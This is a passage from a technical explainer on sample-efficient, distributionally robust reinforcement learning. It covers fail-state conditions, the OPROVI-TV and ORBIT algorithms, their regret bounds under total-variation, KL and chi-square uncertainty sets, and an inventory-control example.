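Two later papers reject the proof. Lu and colleagues write that the 2022 version misuses its own Lemma 12 and that the claimed regret is therefore invalid. He and colleagues report essential flaws in the 2024 version's proofs of Lemmas A.2 and C.5. Both criticisms appear in footnotes that do not explain the errors in detail, and both groups present their own algorithms as the first of their kind, so they have an interest in the earlier proof being wrong.

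Without the full-support assumption, the bound fails on the original two-state example, where regret grows in proportion to K. This check does not rely on either footnote. Dong and colleagues suggested that the assumption "might be an artifact of analysis" because the smallest transition probability does not appear in the bound.

The 2^(−H) variant contradicts the theorem even with the assumption in place. In a chain of twenty copies, H is 60, and every zero transition probability is replaced with 2^(−60). After 10^16 episodes, the learner has most likely still not seen the bad state at a step where the choice matters. Its expected regret, averaged over the two versions, is more than 6 × 10^15. The claimed bound, H²S√(AK), is about 10^12, and its logarithmic factor raises this less than tenfold. No constant factor makes the bound hold in general, because the ratio of the regret to the bound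 grows without limit if H increases and K grows almost as fast as 2^H. The stated theorem is therefore false, whatever the exact error in its proof.

A search found no correction or reply by Dong and colleagues, though one may exist. Regret of order √K is still possible under full support, but a correct bound must also include a factor that grows as the states that matter in the worst case become rarer in training.

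## Conditions under which training data are enough

In the two-state example, not knowing how to act in the bad state hurt the learner because the right action there could still earn something. If there had been an even worse state, where no action could earn anything, the adversary would have sent the learner there instead, and the learner would have lost nothing by not knowing. Lu and colleagues turn this idea into a condition under which interactive learning works for TV sets.

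### A state from which nothing can be earned

Their vanishing minimal value assumption is that the lowest optimal robust value over all states is zero at the first step:

min_s V_1(s) = 0.

Rewards are never negative, so a state has a value of zero only if the adversary can prevent every policy that starts there from earning any reward. Lu and colleagues also assume that episodes do not start in such a state, because if they did, every policy would be optimal.

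The assumption is stated only for step 1, but it also holds at later steps. If a state's optimal robust value is zero at step 1, no action there gives a reward, and for each action the adversary can put all the probability on states whose optimal robust value is zero at step 2. Step 2 therefore also has such a state, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. No policy can do better than the optimal one in these states, so the lowest robust value is zero for every policy at every step.

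The simplest way to meet the assumption is to have a fail-state, a state with zero reward from which the training environment leads only to fail-states. For example, a robot that has tipped over and cannot right itself is in a fail-state if it earns nothing while it lies there. Even if the adversary leaves the training probabilities unchanged, the robot earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Panaganti and colleagues introduced the condition in 2022 to make computation manageable when learning from fixed datasets with many states. Liu and Xu (2024) extended it to interactive learning in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, and *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses it.

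A problem can meet the assumption without having a fail-state. Lu and colleagues give an example with two states, one action and two steps. The first state gives a reward of 1 and leads only to itself. The second gives a reward of 0 and leads to the first with probability ρ. Neither is a fail-state, because the first gives a reward and the second can be left. With ρ = 0.1, an episode that starts in the second state earns an average reward of 0.1 in training. But the adversary can move that 0.1 of probability back to the second state, so the episode never leaves it and the robust value is zero.

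More generally, a state with zero reward meets the assumption if no action leaves it with probability above ρ. The bad state in the impossibility proof also has zero reward, but its two actions leave it with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Both exceed ρ = 0.1, so the adversary cannot block either exit.

### How the unseen state drops out of the formula

The last term of the TV dual form, ρ · (η − min_s V(s))₊, contains the lowest value of any state, which training data may not supply. Under the assumption this minimum is zero, and η is never negative, so the term is simply ρη. The dual form then becomes

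max over η in [0, H] of { (1 − ρ) · η − E_P[(η − V)₊] }.

The remaining terms are the radius, which the learner knows, and an expectation under the training distribution. The learner doesn't have to visit the worst state or even know which state it is.

In the earlier example, the next states were worth 10, 4 and 0 and had training probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 10, the shorter formula gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 7.2, as before.

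Lu and colleagues then rewrite the worst case in a way that makes it clearer why training data are enough. If the lowest value is zero, the worst expected next-state value over the TV set equals

(1 − ρ) · min over q of Σ_s′ q(s′) · V(s′), where q(s′) ≤ P(s′) / (1 − ρ) for every s′.

The minimum is now over distributions in which each next state's probability is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times its training probability, so a next state with training probability zero still has probability zero.

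Lu and colleagues prove this from the dual form, but a direct argument is shorter. The TV adversary does best by moving probability ρ from the highest-valued next states to a state worth zero, where it contributes nothing to the expectation. The remaining probability adds up to 1 − ρ and nowhere exceeds the training probability, so dividing it by 1 − ρ gives a distribution q that respects the limit. Conversely, multiplying any q within the limit by 1 − ρ and putting the remaining probability ρ on a state worth zero gives a distribution in the TV set, because its TV distance from the training distribution is at most ρ. The two minimisations therefore have the same answer.

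In the example, the limit is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the adversary can raise the probability of the state worth 4 from 0.3 to 0.333. This leaves 0.667 for the state worth 10. The expected value is 0.667 × 10 + 0.333 × 4 = 8, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 7.2.

Applying the formula at every step turns the TV problem into a discounted one, in which the reward at step h is multiplied by (1 − ρ)^(h−1). At ρ = 0.1, a reward 20 steps after the first is multiplied by about 0.12. In the TV problem, this factor is the probability that the adversary has not yet sent the learner to a state worth zero.

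### Why rare states stay unimportant

A ratio limit of 1.11 gives enough protection even over a long episode. A factor of 1.11 per step compounds to about 24 after 30 steps, but the discount shrinks at the same rate, so the two effects cancel.

He and colleagues express this in terms of the original TV uncertainty set. They prove that if there are fail-states, the worst-case probability of moving to any state that is not a fail-state is at most the training probability. A path to such a state cannot pass through a fail-state, so multiplying the probabilities along the path shows that a policy reaches the state no more often in the worst case than in training.

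If a policy reaches some state in one training episode in a million, a mistake there loses at most H in reward, so it lowers the policy's robust value by at most H/1,000,000, or 0.00003 when H is 30. In the chain of ten copies, which had no fail-state, a learner lost 0.35 per episode on average because it lacked information about an even rarer state. No action earns reward in a fail-state, so no choice there adds regret. According to He and colleagues, exploring the training environment therefore gives the learner enough information to act well in the worst case. They extend this conclusion to the vanishing minimal value assumption, and the argument does hold there with zero-value states in place of fail-states.

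The learner still has to explore, because the condition removes only the difficulty that robustness adds. The combination lock from the first section has a fail-state if leaving the path means earning nothing for the rest of the episode, but random actions are still just as unlikely to open the lock. Lu and colleagues' algorithm, which relies on the condition, handles the remaining difficulty with exploration bonuses.

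He and colleagues point out that the argument also fails for KL and chi-square sets. In the earlier example, the KL adversary made the state worth 4 more likely because it could not assign probability to the state worth 0. For these sets, He and colleagues replace the condition with a bound on the visitation ratio.

### Limiting the ratio directly

Engineers could also define their uncertainty set by the ratio limit from the start, if they believe that the simulator includes every possible outcome but understates some probabilities by up to a given factor. Lu and colleagues study this set for discounted rewards, where the reward at step h is multiplied by γ^(h−1) and γ is a discount factor below 1. The limit on the ratio is again 1/(1 − ρ).

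They reduce this problem to the TV case by running the equivalence backwards:

- Add an artificial fail-state that the training environment never enters from any real state.
- Replace the ratio limit with a TV set of radius ρ.
- Multiply the reward at step h by (γ/(1 − ρ))^(h−1) instead of γ^(h−1).

The TV worst case introduces a factor of 1 − ρ at each step, which cancels the 1 − ρ in the adjusted rewards and leaves the original discount. The learner needs no new kind of data because acting in the enlarged environment is the same as acting in the original one. Lu and colleagues obtain robust regret of order √(min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SAK), up to logarithmic factors, without assuming anything about the lowest value.

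They do require γ ≤ 1 − ρ, so that the adjusted rewards stay between 0 and 1. This can be a severe restriction. Allowing probabilities to double means setting ρ to 0.5, so γ can be at most 0.5 and a reward ten steps later counts for less than a thousandth of its value. The condition rules out problems without discounting for any positive ρ.

Without heavy discounting, rare states become a problem again. For example, the learner might reach a state only if ten 50-50 transitions in a row all go one way, which happens on average in one training episode out of 1,024. An adversary that can double probabilities can make reaching that state certain, and each additional transition doubles the number of episodes the learner needs for one visit. Lu and colleagues write that problems with a ratio limit naturally avoid support shift. This is true for states that training never reaches, but for rarely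 reached states, the protection comes from the discount.

### What an added fail-state changes

Adding an artificial fail-state can make the discounted problem learnable. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where ρ is 0, adding one leaves the value of every policy unchanged, because no environment under consideration leads to the new state. Lu and colleagues use this to show that their results cover ordinary reinforcement learning without any extra assumption.

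When ρ is positive, the TV adversary can send the learner to the new fail-state from anywhere, which changes the objective. The following values were calculated for this comparison. In the two-state example with ρ = 0.1 and no fail-state, at step 1 the adversary sends the learner from the good state to the bad one, where the right action is worth 0.8. With the fail-state, the adversary sends the learner there instead, and the robust value becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.71 for every policy.

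| Robust value at the start | Right action in the bad state | Wrong action in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 2.79 | 2.72 |
| With an added fail-state | 2.71 | 2.71 |

The new problem is trivial, since all policies are equally good. The impossibility result still holds, because a learner that solves the new problem has learned nothing about the bad state and can still lose 0.07 per episode by the original standard.

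The added state changes how much a mistake lowers the policy's value, but not which action is best in any given state, since the lowest value affects all actions at a step equally when ρ is the same everywhere. Mistakes in states that only the adversary could reach, which the learner had no way of avoiding, no longer lower it.

The same calculation shows what happens if engineers assume a minimum value of zero when the true minimum is higher. The shorter dual formula then applies to the problem with a fail-state added. The learner can still find good actions in the states it visits often, and the robust value it calculates for a policy is no higher than the true one. In the example, a policy with a calculated value of 2.71 has a true robust value of at least 2.72. But the guarantee that the policy is nearly optimal no longer holds.

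### Is the condition realistic?

Ghosh and colleagues object that in realistic settings, where the deployment dynamics are unknown, assumptions such as fail-states are "impractical or hard to justify". Taken literally, this objection is wrong, because the assumption concerns the rewards, the training environment and the radius ρ, all of which engineers can check without knowing anything about deployment. They do need to know how the simulator would behave in states it may never enter. They cannot learn this by interacting with the simulator, but the people who wrote it may know.

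The objection is stronger against the uncertainty set that goes with the condition. A total-variation set of radius ρ around an environment with a fail-state contains environments in which the robot can break down permanently at any step, from any state, with probability ρ. That is a sensible precaution if a hidden defect could stop the robot anywhere, but it is far too pessimistic if the only worry is a slick floor, because a robot standing still on a dry patch is in no danger.

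Lu and colleagues argue that the assumption suits tasks with sparse rewards, where the learner earns nothing until it reaches a goal. Such tasks have many states that give no reward, but that alone does not satisfy the assumption. In a maze where the learner can reach the exit in time from every position, and each move succeeds with a probability well above ρ, the adversary cannot keep the learner's expected reward at zero. The task must also contain a trap, such as a pit or a flat battery, after which the learner can earn nothing.

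A trap can give a nonzero reward and still be treated as a fail-state, as long as no other state gives less. Suppose the robot receives 0.2 per step when it is stuck and at least 0.2 everywhere else. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward turns the stuck position into a fail-state. It also lowers the value of every policy in every environment by 0.2H, so all regrets stay the same. This argument does not cover a trap that gives more reward than some other state.

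### An application to inventory control

In inventory control, a natural simplification of the model creates the fail-state. Lu and colleagues consider a shop that sells one product and orders up to Q units at the start of each of H periods. The state is the stock level, which is at most I and is negative when customers are waiting for units. After the shop orders, random demand of up to D units reduces the stock. The shop pays a fixed cost for each order, a holding cost for each unit left over and a backlog cost for each unit it owes.

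If the backlog exceeds a threshold B, the shop enters an emergency state and stays there until the end of the episode, and the model stops tracking its stock level. Lu and colleagues assign this state the highest possible cost. They define the reward as 1 minus the ratio of the cost to that maximum, so the emergency state is a fail-state, with zero reward in every period.

The shop trains its ordering policy on a model of past demand, but future demand may differ. Lu and colleagues let the demand distribution shift by up to ρ in TV distance. They show that the distribution of the next stock level then also shifts by at most ρ, because each demand leads to only one stock level, though several demands may lead to the same one. They can therefore use the ordinary TV set on transitions. The reward now depends on the next state, so the robust expectation covers the reward and the later value together.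 Both are zero in the emergency state, and the unseen-state term drops out as before.

The number of episodes needed for an ε-optimal robust policy is then of order

min{H, 1/ρ} · H² · (B + I) · Q / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The maximum demand D does not appear, because the model lumps all large backlogs together. Take a year of weekly orders (H = 52) with I = 50, B = 10, Q = 20 and ρ = 0.1. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 3 billion simulated years, before constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound for the hardest problems of that size, and a shop may need far fewer, but it will need a simulator rather than its own sales history.

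Lu and colleagues call the TV set on transitions conservative because it contains every demand shift they want to guard against. It also contains shifts that no change in demand could produce. Suppose demand is never above 10 and the emergency threshold is a backlog of 5. However demand shifts within that limit, a shop with 12 units after ordering cannot have an emergency in this period, but a shop with 4 units can. The TV adversary sends a shop to the emergency state with probability 0.1, whatever its stock. Extra stock still protects against the demand seen in training, but in this model it does not protect against the shift. The policy may therefore keep less safety stock than one designed for the worst shift in demand.

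## Optimistic planning against a pessimistic model

The vanishing minimal value assumption removes the part of the worst case that could not be estimated from any training data. The learner still has to collect data to estimate the rest, and Lu and colleagues propose an algorithm for doing so called OPROVI-TV, short for optimistic robust value iteration for total variation sets. Like UCBVI, it computes inflated values before each episode and follows the policy that is best under them, but it inflates worst-case values. It is therefore pessimistic about how deployment may differ from training and optimistic about what the data leave uncertain about the training environment.

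### Two shifts in opposite directions

Suppose the robot has tried the wet ramp 100 times and reached the loading bay 60 times. The estimated probability of success is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.05, so anything from 0.5 to 0.7 is plausible. An optimistic learner takes 0.7 as the simulator's true probability. It then assumes deployment will be as bad as the radius ρ = 0.1 allows, which moves 0.1 of the probability from the loading bay to the gutter and leaves the loading bay with 0.6. If the loading bay is worth 10 and the gutter 0, the ramp's optimistic robust value is 6.0.

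After 10,000 trials with the same success rate, the highest plausible probability is about 0.61. Subtracting 0.1 leaves 0.51, so the optimistic robust value is 5.1. Further trials bring this value closer to 5.0, the ramp's true robust value, because the upward shift shrinks while the downward shift stays at 0.1.

OPROVI-TV computes the worst case around the observed frequencies and adds a bonus large enough to cover the error in them. This avoids searching all plausible training environments for the one with the best worst case, which a learner could do in principle.

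### One episode of the algorithm

Let N_h(s, a) be the number of earlier episodes in which the learner took action a in state s at step h, and N_h(s, a, s′) the number of those in which the next state was s′. Each episode has four stages:

1. **Estimate the training dynamics.** The estimated probability of s′ is N_h(s, a, s′) / N_h(s, a). If the learner has never tried the action at that step, every next state gets probability 1/S.
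2. **Compute upper and lower robust values.** Starting from zero after step H, the algorithm works backwards with

   Q_up(s, a) = min{ r(s, a) + W(V_up) + b(s, a), min(H, 1/ρ) }

   Q_low(s, a) = max{ r(s, a) + W(V_low) − b(s, a), 0 },

   where V_up and V_low are the values at the following step, W is the estimated worst-case expectation and b is the bonus.
3. **Choose a policy.** In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest Q_up. The state's V_up and V_low are the upper and lower values of that same action.
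4. **Act.** The learner follows the policy for H steps in the training environment and adds the new transitions to its counts.

Lu and colleagues treat the rewards as known, so the algorithm doesn't estimate them. After K episodes, it returns one of its K policies at random.

W is the shorter dual form from the previous section, with estimated probabilities in place of the true ones:

W(V) = max over η in [0, H] of { (1 − ρ) · η − E[(η − V)₊] }.

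A program can compute it by sorting the next states by value, removing a total of ρ in estimated probability from the highest-valued ones, and adding up probability times value for what remains. For the earlier action whose next states are worth 10 and 4, this again gives 7.2.

The algorithm uses zero as the lowest value even when all its upper values are positive. A state that the learner can never reach keeps a high upper value forever, so if W used the lowest upper value instead of zero, the estimates could stay too high permanently, as they did in the two-state example.

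### A choice between two actions

To see how the algorithm explores, suppose the bonus is simplified to 4/√N, where N is the number of visits, and every episode starts with a choice between actions a and b.

| | Visits | Estimated robust value | Bonus | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 400 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Action b | 25 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The learner tries b, although a has the higher estimate. If b's estimate is still 3.6 after 100 visits, its bonus is 0.4 and its upper value is 4.0, so the learner returns to a. If the estimates no longer change, it keeps choosing a, because a's upper value stays above 4.0.

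If b's estimate stays at 3.6, the learner first switches back to a after b's 45th visit, when b's upper value drops just below 4.2. As a's bonus shrinks, the learner occasionally tries b again, but never beyond b's 100th visit. If the estimates are correct, the 75 extra trials of b add 75 × 0.4 = 30 to the robust regret.

Suppose instead that b's true robust value is 4.3 and the first 25 trials were unlucky. A learner that only exploits would stay with a and lose 0.3 per episode, or 300 over 1,000 episodes. The optimistic learner keeps trying b, and the extra data raise b's estimate.

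### What the bonus contains

The actual bonus has four terms:

b = √( c₁ · L · Var[(V_up + V_low)/2] / N ) + (2/H) · E[V_up − V_low] + c₂ · H²S · L / N + 1/√K.

The variance and expectation are taken over the next state under the estimated probabilities, and N is set to 1 for untried actions. L is the logarithm of S³AH²K^1.5/δ, where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Lu and colleagues require the constants c₁ and c₂ to be large enough but do not give their values.

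**The variance term** is the main one. The average of N independent draws has a standard error equal to the standard deviation divided by √N, so an action needs a smaller bonus if its possible next states have similar values. For the action that leads to states worth 10 and 4 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the standard deviation is about 2.7, so the standard error after 400 visits is about 0.14. A bonus based only on the range of values, 0 to 10, would be proportional to 10/√400 = 0.5. The same variance can also be used in the robust calculation, because W depends on the data only through the expectation of (η − V)₊, and cutting values off at η cannot increase their variance.

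Ideally, this term would use the variance of the optimal robust value, but the learner doesn't know that value. Since it lies between V_up and V_low, the algorithm uses the variance of their midpoint instead.

**The gap term** covers the error from that substitution. Lu and colleagues show that using the midpoint changes the variance by at most 4H times the average gap between the upper and lower values of the next states. The term also accounts for the fact that the current policy's value depends on the same data as the estimated probabilities, so the usual standard error does not apply to it directly.

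**The 1/N term** collects the remaining errors, which are large when an action has few visits and shrink quickly as visits increase. With 100 states and 30 steps, H²S is 90,000. At ρ = 0.1 the cap on upper values is 10, so even if c₂ and L were both 1, this term alone would keep an upper value at the cap until the learner had tried the action 9,000 times at that step. Getting useful results sooner would require a smaller bonus, and the proof would no longer apply.

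The last term, 1/√K, is needed because W takes a maximum over infinitely many cut-offs η. The proof bounds the estimation error on a fine grid of cut-offs, and 1/√K covers the rounding to the nearest grid point. Because K, the number of episodes, appears in this term and in L, the engineers have to fix it before training starts.

### The lower value and the cap

The lower value plays no direct part in choosing actions, but it does affect the bonus. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds hold in all K episodes at once:

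V_low ≤ robust value of the current policy ≤ best robust value ≤ V_up.

At the starting state, the current policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most V_up − V_low. The learner cannot observe its robust regret, but it can compute this bound from training data.

The cap on upper values is min(H, 1/ρ), the limit given earlier on how far apart robust values can be under a TV set. The lowest value here is zero, so no robust value exceeds the cap, and lowering larger upper values to the cap does not break the guarantee. With 100 steps and ρ = 0.1, an untried action starts with an upper value of 10 instead of 100. At ρ = 0, the cap is H.

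### Why the bonuses bound the regret

The proof first shows, working backwards from the last step, that V_up is never below the optimal robust value. Raising the next-state values cannot lower W, so if V_up is at least the optimal robust value at step h + 1, then W(V_up) is at least the estimated worst case computed from the optimal values. The bonus covers the difference between the estimated and true worst cases, so Q_up is at least the optimal robust Q-value at step h. A similar argument shows that V_low never exceeds the current policy's robust value.

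The regret is then at most the sum, over all episodes, of the gap V_up − V_low at the starting state. For any action, this gap is at most four bonuses plus the amount by which the gaps at the next step change the worst-case value. Applying this bound at each step of the episode bounds the regret by a sum of bonuses along a path.

That path lies in the training environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in a robust problem it would normally lie in the worst-case environment, where a bonus may never shrink, as in the two-state example.

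The condition that the lowest value is zero lets the proof go back to training paths. W deletes probability from the best next states and leaves the rest as it was, so no next state counts for more than its training probability. (This is the equivalence from the previous section in another form.) For example, suppose an action leads to state X with probability 0.7 and state Y with probability 0.3. X has an upper value of 10 and a lower value of 9, and Y has 5 and 3. With ρ = 0.1,

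- the worst case of the upper values is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.5
- the worst case of the lower values is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.3.

The two worst cases differ by 1.2, which is less than the average gap in training, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. The average gap in training is always at least as large as the difference between the two worst cases, so the bonuses can be added up along the trajectories from which the learner collected its data.

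Without the condition, part of the gap might never close. Suppose the learner knows that X is worth 10 and Y is worth 4, but a third state is unreachable in training and could be worth anything from 0 to 10. In the optimistic calculation, the adversary moves its 0.1 of probability to Y, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. In the pessimistic one, it moves the 0.1 to the third state, which gives 7.2. The gap of 0.4 remains no matter how often the learner repeats the action.

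### Adding up the variance terms

The variance term determines how the regret grows with K. The proof first replaces the variance in the bonus with Var, the variance of the current policy's robust value under the true training probabilities. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of √(Var/N) over all steps of all episodes is then at most √((Σ Var)(Σ 1/N)).

Each of the HSA combinations of step, state and action contributes roughly 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … to the sum of 1/N, so the sum is of order HSA · ln K.

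A simple bound on the variances would use the fact that values lie between 0 and min(H, 1/ρ), so each variance is at most min(H, 1/ρ)². Lu and colleagues prove a better one. If V_h is the policy's robust value at step h, the robust Bellman equation makes the worst-case expectation of V_{h+1} equal to V_h − r_h. The expectation in training is higher by some amount Δ_h ≥ 0, because the training environment is itself a member of the uncertainty set. The variance in training is therefore

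E[V_{h+1}²] − (V_h − r_h + Δ_h)² ≤ E[V_{h+1}²] − V_h² + 2 · min(H, 1/ρ).

Summing the expected variances over an episode cancels the squared values between neighbouring steps, leaving at most 2H · min(H, 1/ρ). For H = 30 steps and ρ = 0.1, this is 600, compared with 3,000 from the simple bound.

Multiplying the two sums and taking the square root gives, with high probability, a robust regret of order

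√( min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SAK ),

up to logarithmic factors and terms that grow more slowly with K. A bonus based on the range of values instead of their variance would multiply the main term by another √min(H, 1/ρ). At ρ = 0.1 that means about three times the regret, and ten times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

The constant factor in the regret bound is very large. The gap term in the bonus multiplies the bound at every step by a factor that Lu and colleagues give as 1 + 12/H. Over H steps this compounds to less than e¹², which the proof can treat as a constant because it does not depend on H, but for H = 30 it is already about 24,000. The bound therefore shows how regret scales with the size of the problem, but it does not predict how much data a particular robot will need.

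### How many episodes are enough

Online-to-batch conversion turns the regret bound into a sample complexity of order

min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA / ε²

episodes, again up to logarithmic factors. Lu and colleagues state this for ε between 0 and c · min{1, 1/(ρH)}, where c is an unspecified positive constant. For 30 steps and ρ = 0.1, the upper end of the range is c/3.

The range of ε is limited because the 1/N term of the bonus adds about H³S²A to the regret, regardless of K. The learner needs about H³S²A/ε episodes to bring this term's contribution to the average regret below ε. That number stays below the stated sample complexity only if ε is at most of order min{1, 1/(ρH)}/S. The published range therefore seems too wide by a factor of S, unless c is allowed to depend on the number of states.

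The H³S²A/ε term can be much larger than the stated formula. With 30 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 360 million episodes and the term gives about 11 billion. In the earlier inventory example, the requirement rises from about 3 billion simulated years to about 100 billion. For small enough ε, the stated formula is larger and the correction no longer matters. A sharper proof might also remove the correction.

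The corollary also states that the learner succeeds with probability 1 − δ using a number of samples that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. Picking one of the K policies at random does not achieve this, since even a low average regret leaves some chance of drawing a bad policy. The learner can instead return the policy with the smallest difference between V_up and V_low at the starting state. The smallest difference is at most the average, and the proof already bounds the sum of these differences. The learner could also stop as soon as the difference falls below ε, because the bounds hold in every episode.

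### Comparison with ordinary and generative-model learning

The following rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The generative-model rate is the one Lu and colleagues cite from Shi and colleagues.

| Problem | Source of data | Data needed | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Interaction | H³SA/ε² | Episodes |
| Robust, discounted rewards | Generative model | min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA/ε² | Single transitions |
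| Robust, lowest value zero | Interaction (OPROVI-TV) | min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA/ε² | Episodes |

At ρ = 0, OPROVI-TV's rate becomes H³SA/ε², the best possible for ordinary interactive learning, and the bound is never higher for larger ρ. So under the vanishing minimal value assumption, learning a robust policy takes the same order of episodes as learning an ordinary one, or fewer.

The last two rows contain the same formula, and Lu and colleagues describe the rates as matching, but the formula counts episodes for OPROVI-TV and single transitions for the discounted method. An episode contains H transitions, so OPROVI-TV needs H times as many transitions as the formula shows. This is probably because the discounted problem has one transition distribution for each state and action, while the episodic problem has a separate one at every step and so H times as many to learn. *ORVIT* (2025), a later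 paper on interactive robust learning, counts samples as T = KH, so its figures must be divided by H to compare them with episode counts.

Shi and colleagues' lower bound shows that the generative-model rate is the best possible in its own setting. Lu and colleagues do not prove a corresponding lower bound for interactive learning under the vanishing minimal value assumption. For positive ρ, the "near-optimal" in their title therefore relies on a comparison with the generative-model setting.

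### Why a larger radius makes learning cheaper

Protecting against a larger set of environments takes less data because of the discount of 1 − ρ per step described in the previous section. This discount caps total values at 1/ρ, which limits the harm from misjudging which next state an action leads to. The learner also doesn't have to estimate the adversary's shift, because it knows ρ in advance.

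With H = 30 steps, the factor min(H, 1/ρ) is 30 at ρ = 0, 10 at ρ = 0.1 and 2 at ρ = 0.5. Below ρ = 1/30, the radius has no effect on the rate. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 reduces the main term of the sample complexity by a factor of 15 for the same ε.

This comparison holds ε fixed in units of reward, though the values shrink as ρ grows. Suppose the engineers instead want an error of at most 1% of the highest possible robust value. That value is 30 at ρ = 0, so ε is 0.3, but it is only 2 at ρ = 0.5, so ε is 0.02. With 100 states and 4 actions, the main term of the bound then grows with the radius, from 120 million episodes to 1.8 billion.

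The bound is also higher than necessary when ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.99, rewards after the current step add at most about 0.01 to the robust value, so a policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward is within about 0.01 of the optimum without any training data. The bound still requires about H²SA/ε² episodes. Lu and colleagues exclude only ρ = 1, where the uncertainty set contains every possible environment and no data are needed.

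The saving also depends on there being a zero-value state that the adversary can use. A larger radius can instead increase bounds that depend on how much more often the agent visits a state in the worst case than in training, such as those of He and colleagues, because it lets the adversary make rare states more common.

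## KL and chi-square sets and the visitation ratio

OPROVI-TV works because states where the learner's choices matter are no more common in the worst case than in training. KL and chi-square sets don't guarantee this, so He and colleagues instead limit how much more common any state can become. The regret bound of their algorithm, ORBIT (online robust Bellman iteration), grows with that limit.

### How much more common a state can become

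For a policy π, let d_h(s) be the probability of being in state s at step h during training, and let q_h(s) be the same probability in the worst-case environment for π. The visitation ratio is

C_vr = sup over π, h and s of q_h(s) / d_h(s).

In an ordinary problem the two environments are the same, so C_vr is 1. In the two-state example with a total-variation (TV) uncertainty set, the agent reaches the bad state with probability 0.1 in the adversary's environment but never in training, so C_vr is infinite. He et al. assume that C_vr is at most polynomial in H, S and A.

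The ratios of individual transitions multiply along a path. In a small environment that He and colleagues constructed, the learner reaches a risky state with probability x during training and, if it acts well there, moves to a state without reward with probability 1/6. A TV adversary with ρ = 1/3 can add 1/3 to both probabilities. The probability of reaching the state without reward is then (x + 1/3)/2 instead of x/6, a ratio of 3 + 1/x. For x = 0.01 this ratio is 103, the product of about 34 for the first transition and 3 for the second.

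The definition of C_vr includes every state, even one where the choice of action doesn't matter. Suppose a problem has an artificial fail-state that the training environment never enters. The TV adversary sends the agent there with probability ρ, so C_vr is infinite, yet OPROVI-TV can still learn the problem. A finite C_vr is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary.

Ghosh and colleagues object that nobody knows C_vr in advance. ORBIT does not need it as an input, so engineers can run the algorithm without knowing it, but they cannot use the regret bound to calculate how many episodes are enough.

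### One loop, six versions

Before each episode, ORBIT works backwards from the last step and computes

Q(s, a) = min{ r̂(s, a) + W(V) + b(s, a), H − h + 1 },

where r̂ is the average observed reward, V is the estimated value at the next step, W is the estimated worst-case expectation and b is the exploration bonus. It then chooses actions and collects data in the same way as UCBVI. Unlike OPROVI-TV, ORBIT computes no lower values, and its bonuses depend on the range of possible values instead of their variance.

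The versions differ only in W and b. W is the dual form for the chosen distance, with observed frequencies in place of the training probabilities. Each distance has a constrained version, with a limit ρ on the distance, and a regularised version, with a penalty β per unit of distance. The table gives the size of the bonus after n trials of an action, omitting constants, logarithms and terms of order 1/K. P_min is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities in training.

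| Distance | Constrained (limit ρ) | Regularised (penalty β) |
|---|---|---|
| TV | HS / √n | H√S / √n |
| KL | (1 + H√S / (ρ · P_min)) / √n | (1 + β · e^(H/β) · √S) / √n |
| Chi-square | (1 + √ρ) · HS / √n | (H + H²/β) · S / √n |

The regularised TV bonus is smaller by a factor of √S because the constrained bonus must cover the estimation error for every cut-off η at once, while the regularised formula has no η. For chi-square, regularisation makes the bonus larger because the variance of the next state's value, which can be as high as H², enters the regularised formula without a square root.

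### Why regret grows with the square root of C_vr

The following argument reproduces the leading terms of the regret bounds. As in the proof for UCBVI, the loss in an episode is at most the estimated value minus the policy's value, which here is its robust value. At each step, this gap is at most two bonuses plus the average gap at the next step in the worst-case environment. The total loss is therefore at most twice the sum of the bonuses along worst-case paths.

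The learner collects its data on training paths, so the proof has to convert one kind of path into the other. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

Σ q/√n ≤ √(Σ q) · √(Σ q/n),

where the sums run over episodes, steps and states. The first sum on the right is HK, because the learner is in exactly one state at each step. In the second, q is at most C_vr · d, and the sum of d/n is of order HSA apart from logarithms. The product is H√(C_vr · SAK). Only one of the two sums contains C_vr, which is why its square root appears in the result.

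Multiplying this product by the bonus sizes in the table (without their 1/√n) gives the leading term for all six versions. For the constrained TV version, it is

H² · S^1.5 · √(C_vr · AK),

and the learner needs about C_vr · H⁴S³A/ε² episodes for an ε-optimal mixture of policies. A hundredfold increase in C_vr means a hundred times as many episodes.

He and colleagues also prove that, for every learning algorithm, there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least of order √(C_vr · K). This lower bound holds for all three distances in both the constrained and the regularised problem, so no algorithm can improve on ORBIT's dependence on C_vr and K across all environments. The lower bound does not contain S, A or H, and ORBIT's dependence on them is far from the best known. At ρ = 0, where C_vr is 1, the constrained TV bound requires H⁴S³A/ε² episodes, compared with H³SA/ε² for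 the best ordinary algorithms. With 30 steps and 100 states, the constrained TV bound requires 300,000 times as many episodes.

The lower bound also requires a minimum number of episodes. A policy can lose at most H per episode, so regret can be of order √(C_vr · K) only if K is at least of order C_vr/H².

### The extra factors for KL

The KL formula contains the logarithm of E_P[exp(−V/ν)]. When this expectation is close to zero, a small error in it causes a large error in the logarithm. With a hard limit ρ, the best ν can itself be close to zero, and then exp(−V/ν) is tiny for every next state with a positive value. He and colleagues prevent this by assuming a minimum probability P_min, but P_min must be known in advance because the bonus contains it. With H = 30, S = 100, ρ = 0.1 and P_min = 0.01, the factor H√S/(ρ · P_min) is 300,000, and the number of episodes grows with its square.

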